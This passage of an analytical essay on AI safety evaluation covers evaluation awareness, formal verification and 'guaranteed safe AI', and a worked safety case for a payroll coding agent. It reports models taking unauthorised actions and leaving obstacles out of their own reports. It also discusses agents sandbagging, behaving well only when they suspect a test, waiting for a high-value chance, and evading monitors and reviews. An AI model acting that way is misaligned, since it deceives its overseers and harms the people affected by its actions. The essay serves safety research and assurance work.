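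How much this matters depends on how the suspicion affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects nine tests in ten, testers will see harm in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per cent of cases. That is about a fifth of the rate in real use, if the model suspects nothing there. But if suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, it doesn't distort the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and complains that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but offered little or no estimate of how recognising them changes its behaviour.

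The effect can even make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to reason about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. How a model interprets the test's purpose seems to explain part of the gap. For example, a model that takes its task for a hacking exercise may treat a warning as part of the puzzle. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

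A change in behaviour can also have two explanations that the same test can't distinguish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

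### Looking inside

Inspecting a model's internals might distinguish these explanations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers computed inside a network represent. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests. An AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. According to cheema, 43 per cent of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

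Behavioural tests can't provide this evidence, because a model may not mention its suspicions. But we only partly understand these numbers, so if the tools find no suspicion, they may have missed it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Inspection can go much further with a small network. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated method for extracting the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers and writing it as Python code. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

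The proof is about the Python code, so a user gets the guarantee only by running the code instead of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing networks with such code in key parts of larger systems. But addition is an especially easy case because everyone agrees on the right answer. Nobody has an equally exact definition of good advice, and a language model that gives advice is far larger than a network that adds.

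### Proofs and forgotten requirements

A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, including inputs that no tester thought of. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about one particular program. But engineers have to decide what to prove, and they can leave something out.

Suppose developers prove that a payroll program never pays anyone more than their contract allows. A program that pays nobody would meet this requirement. If the developers also require the program to pay everyone the right amount on time, it could still email a list of salaries to the whole company.

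A proof about software also usually assumes that the hardware works correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Chip designers already combine proof with testing, often proving that small parts of a chip are correct and then simulating the larger design to look for faults they missed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

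Most of the harm that people worry about happens outside the computer, so a proof about a program's outputs isn't enough. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

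Suppose a warehouse robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and takes half a second to stop. The specification is that it must never be moving within a metre of a person. The world model allows people to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. While the robot is stopping, it and a person can get at most 2 metres closer together. The verifier therefore lets the robot move only while everyone is more than 3 metres away.

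This works without anyone understanding how the robot's network chooses a route. It also doesn't require predicting where people will walk, because the world model includes every direction they could take. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach to human behaviour because an accurate predictor of people would itself be an AGI.

The guarantee fails if somebody rides a scooter through the warehouse at 6 metres per second. Engineers can include scooters in the world model, but the robot then has to stop whenever anyone is within 5 metres, so it may hardly move in a busy warehouse.

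The proposal comes in weaker and stronger versions. The world model could be a simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have checked, or a model with a proof that connects it to the laws of physics. Verification methods range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the methods near the strong end to give high assurance.

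### Is the world too complicated?

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needn't be complete and should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if ε is one in 100,000 and the plan has 10,000 steps, this bound is about 90 per cent. But it is difficult to justify a value for ε, because it has to allow for mistakes that nobody has thought of.

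They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to verify such systems. I don't think this follows, because planning only requires predicting the intended result, while verification requires ruling out every harmful side effect that the specification covers. For example, a company can be confident that a new pesticide will kill beetles without knowing how it will affect nearby rivers.

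Their final reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is true, so "guaranteed" always means guaranteed if those assumptions hold.

The specification determines how much of the world the model has to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the machine mainly has to compare strings of letters. But to prove that a machine can't make anything dangerous, we would need to know what every possible sequence does in the body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, thinks one biological proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

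Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is just as difficult, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about people's lives. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but the chatbot might reduce complaints by persuading people it had harmed that it had helped them. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental limits. This is itself a general argument, and it matters much more for specifying "harm" than for specifying a distance of one metre.

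*On Controllability of AI* also quotes Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues think current theories are accurate enough in the conditions where today's AI systems run, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. For most systems, a model that omits an ordinary object, such as a scooter, is a more realistic problem than new physics.

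In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied that he and his co-author Max Tegmark don't need to verify general software, because they want people to design systems for verification. He expected AI to reach PhD level at proving theorems by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. But even an excellent theorem prover can't correct a world model that omits relevant objects, such as scooters.

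### Omohundro's drives and Omohundro's proofs

Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A year earlier, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had proposed precise "guardrails" on the actions that AI systems can take. Even an AI that nobody understands would have to supply a proof that the action it recommends is safe. People would then need to trust the proof checker, which can be only a few hundred lines long.

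This fits well with Omohundro's 2008 claim that the drives will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. At the time he favoured changing what the system values, but under the 2023 proposal the chess robot could keep its drive for resources. To break into a bank's computers, it would have to prove that doing so doesn't violate anyone's property rights. Being more intelligent wouldn't help it prove something false, as long as the checker works. Omohundro's general claim gives people a reason to demand a proof, but the proof has to be about a particular system and what it does.

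His warning about loopholes now applies to the specification, because a more capable robot will find more plans that satisfy it but still cause harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that their approach is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They distinguish an AGI world that turns out to be safe from one that people can be extremely confident is safe, so an AGI without a proof could still be harmless. But calling their approach the only path is a claim about every other approach, so they can't establish it just by showing that proofs would work.

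### A safety case for a coding agent

In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines covered only training.

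By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), use by staff, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on containment during training and more on alignment once the model has wider access, so an argument that is good enough for one stage may not be for the next.

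OpenAI has also asked outside groups to assess its models. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. Mowshowitz lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
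- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Here is a made-up safety case that uses similar claims. A company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its payroll software for three months. The agent works on a copy of the code, and a change goes live only after an AI monitor and a human reviewer approve it. The company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent deliberately gets a harmful change into the live software. It expects the agent to have an opportunity to try in about 20 jobs.

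| Step | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| 1. Changes can go live only through the review. Engineers checked the set-up and couldn't get around it. | evidence about this design |
| 2. In 3,000 test jobs, the agent had a chance to plant a harmful change and never did. | evidence about this design |
| 3. A capable agent with a harmful goal would have reason to behave well under test. | general premise |
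| 4. In 600 of the test jobs, inspection found no sign that the agent suspected a test. | evidence about this design |
| 5. An agent with a harmful goal would take a chance like this if it thought the job was real. | general premise |
| 6. The agent wrote 1,000 harmful changes on request, and the review stopped 990 of them. | evidence about this design |
| 7. A capable agent would do its best when testers ask it to hide a flaw. | general premise |

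Because of step 3, the company counts only the 600 jobs in which the agent didn't seem to suspect a test. None of them produced a harmful change, so the company can be 95 per cent confident that the agent would attempt one in fewer than 1 in 200 such jobs. Over 20 jobs, it would make at most 0.1 attempts on average. The review misses 1 harmful change in 100, so the chance that one goes live is at most about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, which just meets the company's limit.

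If the company drops step 3, it has no reason to leave out the other 2,400 test jobs. The same calculation with all 3,000 gives a risk of 1 in 5,000. The case now looks five times as strong, although the company has learned nothing new about the agent. It has only replaced step 3 with the assumption that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. The company could look for evidence of this by comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI did for warnings, but only after the agent starts work.

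Without step 5, the case fails completely. An agent with a harmful goal might pass up 600 small opportunities and wait for a payroll run worth millions. We then couldn't use its perfect test record to bound how often it will try during the three months. If it tries in all 20 jobs, the chance that the review misses at least one attempt is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. More tests of the same kind can't establish step 5, because an agent that is waiting and an agent with no harmful goal would get the same results.

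Step 7 fails if the agent "sandbags", or deliberately performs below its ability. Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers this possible, and that a model might do it to be monitored less. If the agent gave the testers easy flaws and held back its best ideas, the review might miss far more than 1 in 100 of its real attempts. Step 7 would then also conflict with step 3, because an agent with reason to behave well under test may also have reason to hide its skill.

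Steps 3 and 5 reason as Omohundro did, from an agent's goal to what would help it achieve that goal. A critic can reject them by arguing that this model isn't such an agent, but the company then needs a reason beyond the test results themselves to think that those results will hold in real use.

Step 1 doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Suppose the company lets the agent edit only the wording of help pages, and proves that those pages can't affect payments. The company can then rule out fraudulent payments without assuming anything about the agent's goals, but the agent can no longer fix payroll bugs.

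### The next model

If the company replaces the agent with a newer model from the same developer, the new model is a different design even if its architecture is the same. OpenAI warns that the evidence behind people's confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. That seems right, because a good score is weaker evidence of alignment when the model is more likely to recognise that it is being tested.

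In the payroll example, suppose the new model also gets through 3,000 test jobs without planting a harmful change. But it suspects tests more often, so the company can count only 60 of them instead of 600. It is also better at hiding flaws, so the review misses 5 in 100 instead of 1. The company can now be confident only that the model would try in fewer than 1 in 20 such jobs, which allows one attempt on average over the 20 jobs. The calculated risk is about 5 per cent, or 50 times the old figure, even though the new model did as well in the tests as the old one.

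The company can reuse the parts of the case that don't depend on the model, such as the rule that every change must go through the review. But it should check that the stronger model can't get around the review. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its containment for the same reason. The company has to repeat the tests, the inspection and the trial of the review. It doesn't have to redo the premise that a capable agent would have reason to behave well under test, which probably fits the new model better because that model is more capable.

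Developers don't have to assess each new model from scratch. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 presents alignment risk as a "delta", or difference, from its earlier assessment. OpenAI compares models by having each one continue the same set of real conversations, although flaws in the simulated tool responses can reveal that the setting is artificial.

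A developer who wants to apply a conclusion to the next model needs a claim about a class of models, such as that models with this kind of training don't plant harmful changes. The developer can check the claim against earlier models. If it held for five in a row, it will probably hold for the sixth, unless the sixth differs in a way that matters, for example by being the first that can recognise the tests.
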